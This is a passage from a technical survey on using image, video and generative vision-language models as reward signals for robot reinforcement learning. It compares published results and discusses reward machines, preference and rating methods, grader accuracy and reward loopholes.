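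*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) compared image and video similarity on more tasks. The image encoder, SigLIP-B, read the current frame, and the video encoder, InternVideo2, read the last eight. The agents learned from fixed recordings, which included attempts at the same tasks. The table shows the average score for each group of tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour. Each pair gives the image encoder's score first, then the video encoder's.

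| Training method | Standing (3 tasks) | Walking and running (7 tasks) | Kitchen (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| TD3+BC | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.01 |
| TD3 | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.33 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.71 |

IQL and TD3+BC keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so the reward has less influence. With these methods, video made no difference to walking and running. The reward has more influence in the other two methods, one of which, WM-CLIP, trains the agent inside a learned simulation of its environment. With these two, video greatly improved walking and running but did little for standing or made it worse, as one would expect if the video encoder registers motion.

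The kitchen results complicate this explanation. The video encoder also improved results on tasks whose goals are visible in a single frame, such as an open microwave or a light that is on. The two encoders are different models with different training data, so the number of frames may not be the main cause. Giving the video encoder eight copies of the current frame would test whether the improvement comes from the additional frames or from the encoder itself.

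In Minecraft, however, using a single frame worked better than using video on three of four tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained with CLIP on the current frame and agents trained with MineCLIP on the last 16. The CLIP agents succeeded more often at fighting a spider (59% against 11%), milking a cow (37% against 31%) and shearing a sheep (40% against 20%). The MineCLIP agents did better only at hunting a cow (9% against 2%). Each figure comes from only three training runs. Jiang and colleagues had reached 84% at milking with MineCLIP, so its low scores here are probably due largely to the training set-up, which left out the original method's technique of having the agent imitate its own best attempts.

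The choice of frames also affects how fast a motion appears. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a video encoder eight frames spread evenly over the episode so far. Those frames are 2 steps apart after 16 steps and 20 apart after 160, so a steady walk appears to speed up tenfold, and a quick knock on a door can fall between two frames.

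Reading the last eight frames keeps the speed constant but covers only a short time. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that an agent lying on the ground may need more than eight frames to get up and start running. Their method turns the prompt into a short sequence of target states and rewards the agent for matching it. It first finds the point in the agent's path where the sequence fits best, to allow for the time spent getting up. It averaged 0.78 on walking and running.

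A flip is harder still, because a robot that has landed on its feet looks like one that never jumped, and a frame from the middle of a flip may look like a frame of a fall. Telling a forward flip from a backward one also requires at least two frames.

### Rewarding the difference between two frames

Comparing two frames is cheaper than encoding a video. Adeniji and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called ZeST, on a simulated robot arm. It uses CLIP, the goal prompt x and a second prompt x₀ that describes the reverse action, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". With F for the image embedding, L for the text embedding and s₀ for the first frame of the episode, the reward for frame s is

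r = (F(s) − F(s₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀)).

The formula appears to measure a change, but multiplying it out gives

r = F(s) · (L(x) − L(x₀)) − F(s₀) · (L(x) − L(x₀)).

The second term is constant throughout the episode, so the reward varies only with the current frame's similarity to "open microwave" minus its similarity to "close microwave". This subtraction is useful because it largely cancels out the microwave itself. But if the kitchen robot's two histories start from the same picture, taken before the first step, they still receive the same final reward.

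The R3M encoder uses a more flexible version of this idea. A small network takes the first frame, the current frame and the instruction, and scores how well the instruction describes the change between the two frames. It can recognise that a microwave was closed and is now open. But it doesn't receive the frames in between, so it has no record of the order of the steps.

Adeniji and colleagues plotted the scores from R3M, ZeST and the video encoder along expert episodes. All three were very noisy, though R3M's followed progress best. They concluded that such scores were too unreliable to define a task and used R3M's only for pretraining, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for a novelty reward. On a cup-lifting task, pretraining without the novelty reward worked about as well with snippets of Shakespeare as with sensible instructions, but when the novelty reward was included, sensible instructions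 worked much better.

Scores computed from single frames cannot specify some motions, even when the agent is rewarded for changes in the score. Chen and colleagues built a small example called RingWorld, in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. A clockwise lap and an anticlockwise lap visit the same positions, so they receive the same total under any single-frame reward. Standing still at the highest-scoring position receives at least as much. If the reward is instead the change in score from one position to the next, the total over a full lap is zero in either direction.

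The reward has to depend on the two frames together, for example by giving +1 for each step clockwise and −1 for each step back. Chen and colleagues trained a network on pairs of frames, which a generative vision-language model had labelled by which frame was closer to the goal. The network compares the current frame with an earlier one, normally from 16 steps before. The reward is +1 if the network rates the current frame as closer to the goal, −1 if it rates the earlier one as closer, and 0 if its output is uncertain or changes when the two frames are swapped. In RingWorld, agents learned with this reward but failed with a single-frame one.

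Comparing frames doesn't help if the encoder ranks them wrongly. When Chen and colleagues tested CLIP on pairs of frames from a drawer-opening task, it picked the better frame only 7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewarding increases in CLIP's score would mostly reward the arm for closing the drawer.

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) trained CLIP to recognise the motion between two consecutive frames. For each task, a person writes an ordered list of motions that ends with the goal state. The list for opening a drawer has four entries: reach the handle, hook it, pull the drawer, and drawer open. CLIP compares the pair of frames with each entry, and the reward is the position of the best match divided by the length of the list, which here gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Movements that fit no entry get a reward of zero.

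CLIP normally takes one image, so Dang and Edelkamp adapted it to take two frames by duplicating the weights of its first layer and halving them. Before fine-tuning, this layer gives the same output for two frames as for their average, so swapping the frames changes nothing. The encoder has to learn the direction of motion from fine-tuning, for which they collected 100,000 labelled pairs per task, including pairs from untrained and partly trained agents.

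On six Meta-World tasks, agents with this reward did better than agents with either Meta-World's default reward or a fine-tuned CLIP that compared single frames with the goal. A version that computed the motions from exact positions did better still. The image version sometimes did much worse than that one because the encoder misidentified motions.

The rising rewards encourage the agent to move down the list, but they do not track which steps the agent has completed. Under this scheme, the kitchen robot would get the same high reward for cutting the bread whether or not the knife was clean.

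### Tracking completed steps

A reward machine keeps this record outside the encoder. It consists of a set of stages, rules for moving between them, and a detector for each event that matters. At every step, the detectors report what has happened, and the machine looks up the next stage and the reward. For the kitchen robot, the rules could be:

| Current stage | After cutting chicken | After washing the knife | After cutting bread |
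|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Dirty knife | Start | Failed |
| Dirty knife | Dirty knife | Clean knife | Failed |
| Clean knife | Dirty knife | Clean knife | Done |

The correct history moves the machine from Start to Dirty knife, then Clean knife, then Done. In the wrong history, washing the knife leaves the machine at Start, cutting the chicken moves it to Dirty knife, and cutting the bread moves it to Failed. The last frame is the same in both cases, but the reward can now differ because the machine ends at a different stage.

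The agent also has to know the current stage. If the knife looks the same clean or dirty, an agent that sees only the camera image can't tell whether to wash it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore give the agent an embedding of a sentence that describes the stage. They trained agents on up to ten grid-puzzle tasks at once. Agents given the machine's rewards without this embedding learned several tasks but struggled as the number grew, while agents given both still performed well on ten.

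Rewards for intermediate stages can create loopholes. If reaching the Clean knife stage gives 0.2 every time, the robot can collect more reward by repeatedly cutting chicken and washing the knife. Subtracting 0.2 whenever the knife gets dirty again cancels the gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the machine leaves the best policy unchanged if no loop of stages has a positive total reward and finishing the task yields more than any unfinished attempt.

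They write that all their machines avoid profitable loops, but the one they print for Meta-World contains such a loop. Approaching the object earns 0.2, and grasping it earns another 0.4. Letting go loses 0.4 and returns the machine to its first stage, so each round leaves the agent 0.2 ahead. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0 before discounting, while completing the task earns 2.9 from the machine. Agents did well on most of these tasks, so they may never have found the loop. However, a person had to rescale the rewards because agents had been grasping the object without moving it to its target.

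The language model that wrote the machines sometimes missed a case. Its first machine for a key-and-door puzzle had no rule for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it, and a person had to point this out.

The machine keeps track of the order of events, which makes the encoder's task easier. In the kitchen, the detectors only need to recognise chicken, a knife under running water, and bread, and even a bag-of-words encoder might manage most of that. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, by contrast, described a whole history in one prompt when they tried CLIP as a reward: the agent has moved the ball, picked up the key, opened the door and reached the goal room. A single frame can show where the agent is now, but not everything it did on the way.

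However, a machine needs more reliable detectors than an ordinary similarity reward does. Each detector must output yes or no, but contrastive scores have no natural threshold for separating the two. A mistake also has a longer effect, because it can move the agent on to the next stage.

BiMI, the reward that Huang and colleagues tested in games, already works like a simple reward machine with a contrastive encoder as its detector. In Minigrid, about 70% of the matches the encoders accepted were correct. With detectors of that quality and independent errors, all three steps of a three-step task would have happened in only 34% of the runs marked complete. Creus Castanyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using programs that read the exact state of the simulator. Their method also allows a detector that queries another model about the image, but they didn't test one.

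A machine can turn some motions into a sequence of still pictures. Opening a door becomes "door closed" followed by "door open", and a flip becomes "upright", "upside down" and "upright" again. The designer still has to rule out other ways of passing through the same stages, since a headstand would also count as a flip under these rules. Walking could become "left foot in front" and "right foot in front", repeated endlessly, but a robot that shuffled its feet on the spot would satisfy that too.

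## Whether models that answer in words judge these goals better

A reward machine needs yes-or-no detectors, but a similarity score has no natural cut-off for "yes". A generative vision-language model can answer a question such as "Is the knife under running water?" directly. It also doesn't have to condense the picture into one vector before comparing it with the text, so it can connect "on top of" with particular parts of the picture. Testing these models on relational and fine-grained goals would show whether CLIP's failures come mostly from the similarity score or from a wider weakness in machine vision.

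### Scores, ratings and preferences

A designer can ask the model to score a whole video, for example 4 out of 5 for a nearly complete task. *RoboReward* does this, and the agent receives the score at the end of the episode. The designer can also ask for a rating of a single frame or a short segment, such as bad, average or good, as Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*.

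RL-VLM-F, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks for preferences instead. The model describes two frames and how they differ with respect to the goal. A second query turns the description into a choice of frame, or "unsure", and the method discards the unsure pairs. A small network then learns a score r for each frame, chosen so that

P(frame i is better than frame j) = exp(r(i)) / ( exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)) )

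agrees with the choices as well as possible. If r is 1 higher for one frame, the formula gives a 73% chance that the model prefers it. The agent's reward is r, so the large model doesn't have to judge every step.

Preferences, like cosine similarity, only rank frames, so no value of r means that the task is complete. Luu and colleagues also point out that a model often ranks one of two equally bad attempts above the other.

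### Which frame is closer to the goal

Chen and colleagues tested CLIP and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a generative model from Google, on 100 pairs of frames from each task. They also trained agents with CLIP's similarity score, with RL-VLM-F using Gemini's preferences, and with their own method, which combines a score for the current frame with a reward for progress since an earlier one. The table shows Gemini's accuracy with the short prompt they used in training.

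| Task | CLIP picks the better frame | Gemini picks the better frame | Agent success, CLIP | Agent success, RL-VLM-F | Agent success, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a glass without spilling | 48% | 58% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 56% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 47% | 87% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 7% | 84% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
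| Fight a spider | 50% | 82% | 59% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 62% | 78% | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 64% | 80% | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 59% | 76% | 2% | 29% | 52% |

Each success rate is based on 15 test episodes, five for the best checkpoint from each of three training runs. Small differences therefore mean little, but Gemini was more accurate than CLIP on every task.

The drawer task is the clearest case of a fault in the similarity score. CLIP must detect the drawer's movement, since reversing all its answers would make 93% of them right. Its text embedding evidently points in the wrong direction for this scene. Gemini could relate the same pictures to the goal correctly, though its prompt was worded differently ("maximise drawer opening" instead of "The drawer is opened").

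On the water task, Gemini's choices were only slightly better than guessing, yet the agents always succeeded. A network trained on thousands of labels can average out random errors, but it would learn consistent ones. This may be why Chen and colleagues got worse results when they queried a small generative model, Phi-3.5, at every step instead of training a network on its answers.

Asking Gemini to describe both frames before choosing raised its accuracy from 58% to 70% on the water task and from 73% to 87% on the ball task. But it lowered accuracy on the spider task from 82% to 62%, so more reasoning in words doesn't always improve judgement.

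Some generative models did no better than CLIP. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored between 50% and 54% on each of the ten tasks that Chen and colleagues tried. Müller and Kudenko found a bias toward the second image, which can produce such scores. For each of four Meta-World tasks, they took 100 frames and showed every ordered pair to Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter model. It chose the second frame at least 80% of the time, and its accuracy was between 48% and 59%.

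The published counts suggest that Ovis2 sometimes judged the frames better than its accuracy indicates. On the window task, it chose the first frame in only 639 of 10,000 comparisons. To reach an overall accuracy of 54.7%, it must have been right in about nine out of ten of those. The same calculation gives about three in ten on the drawer task, so the model did misjudge the frames there. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would remove much of its bias toward the second frame, but it wouldn't help on the drawer task.

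### Absolute and relative judgements

The score r in RL-VLM-F is an absolute judgement, because it depends only on the current frame. Chen and colleagues found absolute judgements most useful when progress has a clear order, as when a cube gets closer to a hole. Relative judgements, which compare the current frame with an earlier one, helped more on long tasks and tasks where the order of states is ambiguous. Cyclic movement, such as the laps in RingWorld, requires relative judgements no matter how well the model understands "clockwise".

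Absolute scores also drifted during training. When Chen and colleagues scored one expert demonstration with the network after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, the absolute scores changed substantially, while the running total of relative judgements stayed more consistent. The formula for preferences helps explain the drift, because adding the same number to every r leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the preferences don't fix the overall level of the reward.

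Relative judgements could also create a loophole. The reward is 0 whenever the network's judgement is uncertain, so an agent that advanced quickly and retreated very slowly might repeatedly collect the +1 for progress without ever receiving the −1 for regress. Chen and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and adding the absolute score makes it less rewarding because the agent then loses reward while it is far from the goal.

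### Ratings on Meta-World and ALFRED

Luu and colleagues compared ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro with similarity scores from CLIP and from RoboCLIP, which compares a video embedding with the text. They used three Meta-World tasks and 20 tasks in ALFRED, a simulated home with written instructions. They grouped the ALFRED tasks into picking up an object, putting it somewhere, cooling it in a fridge and cleaning it under a tap.

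The paper reports success rates as learning curves, without exact figures. Agents trained on ratings did best on six of the seven tasks or groups. RL-VLM-F did about as well as ratings on the drawer task but nearly failed on ALFRED, where the limit of 1,500 queries left only 75 preferences per task. Similarity scores gave some useful guidance, but the success rates of agents trained on them fluctuated throughout training. For picking up and putting down objects, ratings even worked better than the simulator's own reward, which agents received only when they completed a task.

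Gemini had some help in these tests. Luu and colleagues removed the robot arm from the Meta-World pictures so that the arm could not hide the object. In ALFRED, the prompt listed the robot's actions, such as picking something up or switching something on. Gemini didn't have to recognise from the pictures that the robot had turned on the tap, so its success at cooling and cleaning is weak evidence that it can see the order of events.

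But the list didn't name the objects, so Gemini had to identify them itself. In one example, the robot approached the mug it was supposed to pick up, then took a bowl from the sink. Gemini rated the last steps as bad. A score based on matching nouns could easily have rewarded the approach without penalizing the mistake at the end.

To check the ratings, Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the frames of an expert demonstration ten times and compared its "good" and "bad" ratings with the simulator's record of success. Gemini was right 90% of the time for sweeping a cube into a hole, 67% for the ball and 65% for the drawer. Unlike the cube, which is either in the hole or not, a drawer can be partly open, and with only two levels Gemini sometimes rated a successfully opened drawer as bad. Three levels worked better for the drawer, two worked best for the cube, and four made both worse.

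Part of this disagreement comes from the instruction. The simulator counts a drawer as open once it has moved a certain distance, but "open the drawer" doesn't specify how far. For a real robot, Luu and colleagues used the instruction "Open the drawer with the blue handle until the green line is fully visible," which defines how far to open the drawer by a mark that a camera can show. The robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% when it learned from a reward at the end of each demonstration and 23% when it only imitated the demonstrations.

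Training also has to tolerate wrong ratings. The usual penalty, −log P, grows without limit as the probability P that the network gives to a label approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate the total penalty. Luu and colleagues instead used the sum of the absolute differences between the label and the predicted probabilities, a sum that can't exceed 2 for any rating. This helped more than any of their other changes to the training method. Müller and Kudenko found no benefit from a similar change when training on preferences, perhaps because a bias toward choosing the second frame largely cancels out when the frames appear in random order.

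### RoboReward: scoring real robots

Simulated scenes are a poor test of graders meant for real robots. The *RoboReward* benchmark contains 2,831 real robot videos from 14 types of robot. For each video, the grader scores the final result against the instruction. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means complete success.

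Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers used them to create examples of failure. They changed the instruction for some videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Another 1,000 videos came from RoboArena, a collection of real attempts that people had already scored.

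The table gives the average distance between a grader's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average distance of 1.2.

| Grader | All videos | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
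| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B fine-tuned on 45,000 scored videos. GPT-5 mini ranked high, above the larger GPT-5, but this result calls for some caution because the researchers used GPT-5 mini to check the artificial failures, and the people who verified the final labels saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

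Removing the artificial failures from training made a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version less accurate. Its error rose from 0.845 to 1.075 without the shortened videos, and to 1.450 when the changed instructions were also removed. Contrastive training rarely includes such near misses, and these results suggest that a generative model needs them too.

The researchers then used two of the graders to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each result.

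| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, gave the maximum score when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. An agent trained on this score gets no extra reward for letting go, which may be why training barely improved its success at the task. The model also gave the maximum score when the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still closed.

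The researchers asked the same model to describe these videos in detail. It named the objects correctly, but it also described the gripper placing the monkey on the towel and closing around the drawer handle, neither of which the videos clearly showed. In the video where the robot did open the drawer, the description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. The model recognised the scene but either described the usual outcome or missed the real one. CLIP has trouble with the same part of the task, but it outputs only a score, so it can't describe events that didn't happen.

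### When "yes" is too easy

Some methods need only a decision about whether an attempt succeeded. *VLAW* showed 16 frames of each attempt to a grader based on Qwen3-VL 4B and asked whether the robot had completed the instruction. On 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, its direct answers were:

| | Grader answered yes | Grader answered no |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 |

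The grader was bad at telling successes from failures, accepting 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures. *VLAW* describes its answers as overly optimistic because it accepted eight failures, but it wasn't too lenient overall, since it answered yes 23 times and there were 22 successes.

A direct answer is whichever word is more probable, so it can be "yes" even when the probability of "yes" is barely above one half. The researchers instead used that probability itself and accepted an attempt only if it exceeded 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives. However, raising the threshold doesn't make the grader better at ranking attempts, and it can also reject more real successes.

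Rejecting some successes was acceptable in *VLAW* because a learned video simulator generated 500 imagined attempts per task, and the robot learned only from the accepted ones. A rejected success was easy to replace, while an accepted failure gave the robot a bad example to copy. After two rounds, the average success rate on five kinds of task had risen from 46% to 87%. Training only on successful real attempts raised it to 75%. A robot that rarely succeeds and has no such simulator can't discard as many successes and still have enough to learn from.

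A finer scale can also reduce the damage from mistakes. In simulated tests for *RoboReward*, agents learned faster from a grader trained to predict progress on a five-point scale than from one trained to predict success or failure. A wrong success-or-failure judgment gives the agent the opposite of the right reward, while a wrong progress score is often off by only one point.

### Cost per judgement

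Chen and colleagues measured the time per judgement on one graphics card. CLIP took 0.03 seconds, five generative models took 0.20 to 1.17 seconds, and Gemma 3 took 10.36 seconds. CLIP needed 1 gigabyte of memory, compared with 10 to 22 for the others.

Scoring every step of a million-step training run would take about 8 hours with CLIP, 4 days with a model that needs 0.34 seconds per judgement, and 4 months with Gemma 3. In practice, researchers query generative models much less often. Chen and colleagues asked for 50 comparisons per 1,000 steps and trained a small network on the answers. Over a million steps, that makes 50,000 comparisons, which would take under 5 hours at 0.34 seconds each, less time than CLIP would need to score every step. Luu and colleagues used at most 10,000 ratings for each Meta-World task.

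Müller and Kudenko could save money by using small models because their agents also received a true task reward, which allowed potential-based shaping to limit the harm from wrong labels. In a test with simulated labels, learning sped up noticeably once at least 60% of the labels were correct.

Grading once per episode requires even fewer judgements, but each one takes more computation. *FLORA* (2026), a set of models for producing robot training data, gives most of the general-purpose models in its comparison up to 64 frames per video and lets them write up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) before answering. Such detailed judgements are practical at the end of an episode but not at every step. FLORA's own grader gives only a score.

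### What current models still get wrong

Most of these experiments used older models as graders, and current models may do better. In January, the best general-purpose model had an error of 0.691 on the *RoboReward* benchmark. The labels may account for part of that error, since only one person checked each one and the difference between scores of 3 and 4 is partly a matter of opinion.

An average error of 0.69 could mean that 69% of the scores are off by one point, which would do little harm. It could also mean that about 17% are off by four points, with complete failures getting full marks. An agent trained on those scores would find and exploit the large errors.

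*D&A* (November 2026) finds that graders still often credit failed attempts with progress that didn't happen, partly because they are biased toward treating the robot in the video as successful. Asking a leading model only for a score also tends to produce a verdict of success or failure, with little in between. The paper instead has the model describe what changes in the scene and define success in words before scoring the attempt. This method matched or beat graders trained specifically for the task. But it depends on an accurate description, and the monkey and drawer examples show that a description can contain the same mistake as the score.

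Capable generative models seem to make fewer errors about which object the robot moved, or whether a drawer is opening or closing. These errors come largely from the use of a similarity score. The models still have difficulty judging whether a gripper has really grasped a handle or released a toy, which points to a wider weakness in machine vision.

Results on the order of events fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o did better than contrastive encoders on short sequences, but it got worse as the sequences grew longer. *Robo2Process* (2026) compared 11 open models and found that those that better understood how a task unfolds also tended to make smaller errors on the *RoboReward* benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.82). But training models on this skill brought uneven gains, especially on questions about time.

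There is less evidence on counts and negated goals. One task in *VLAW* was to erase every mark from a whiteboard, and the robot's success rate rose from 46% to 86%. This suggests a generative grader can be useful when the goal is for something to be absent. But the 40 hand-checked attempts don't show how accurate the grader was on that task, and none of these studies tested exact counts separately.

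*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents that paraphrasing an instruction can still change the reward a grader gives the same attempt. This matters more for a robot that takes instructions from many people than for a single agent with a fixed instruction, where it is more important that the grader ranks attempts correctly under that wording.

Some failures come from the picture, so a better model can't fix them. If the gripper hides the last few millimetres of a peg, the model should return no judgement or request another camera angle.
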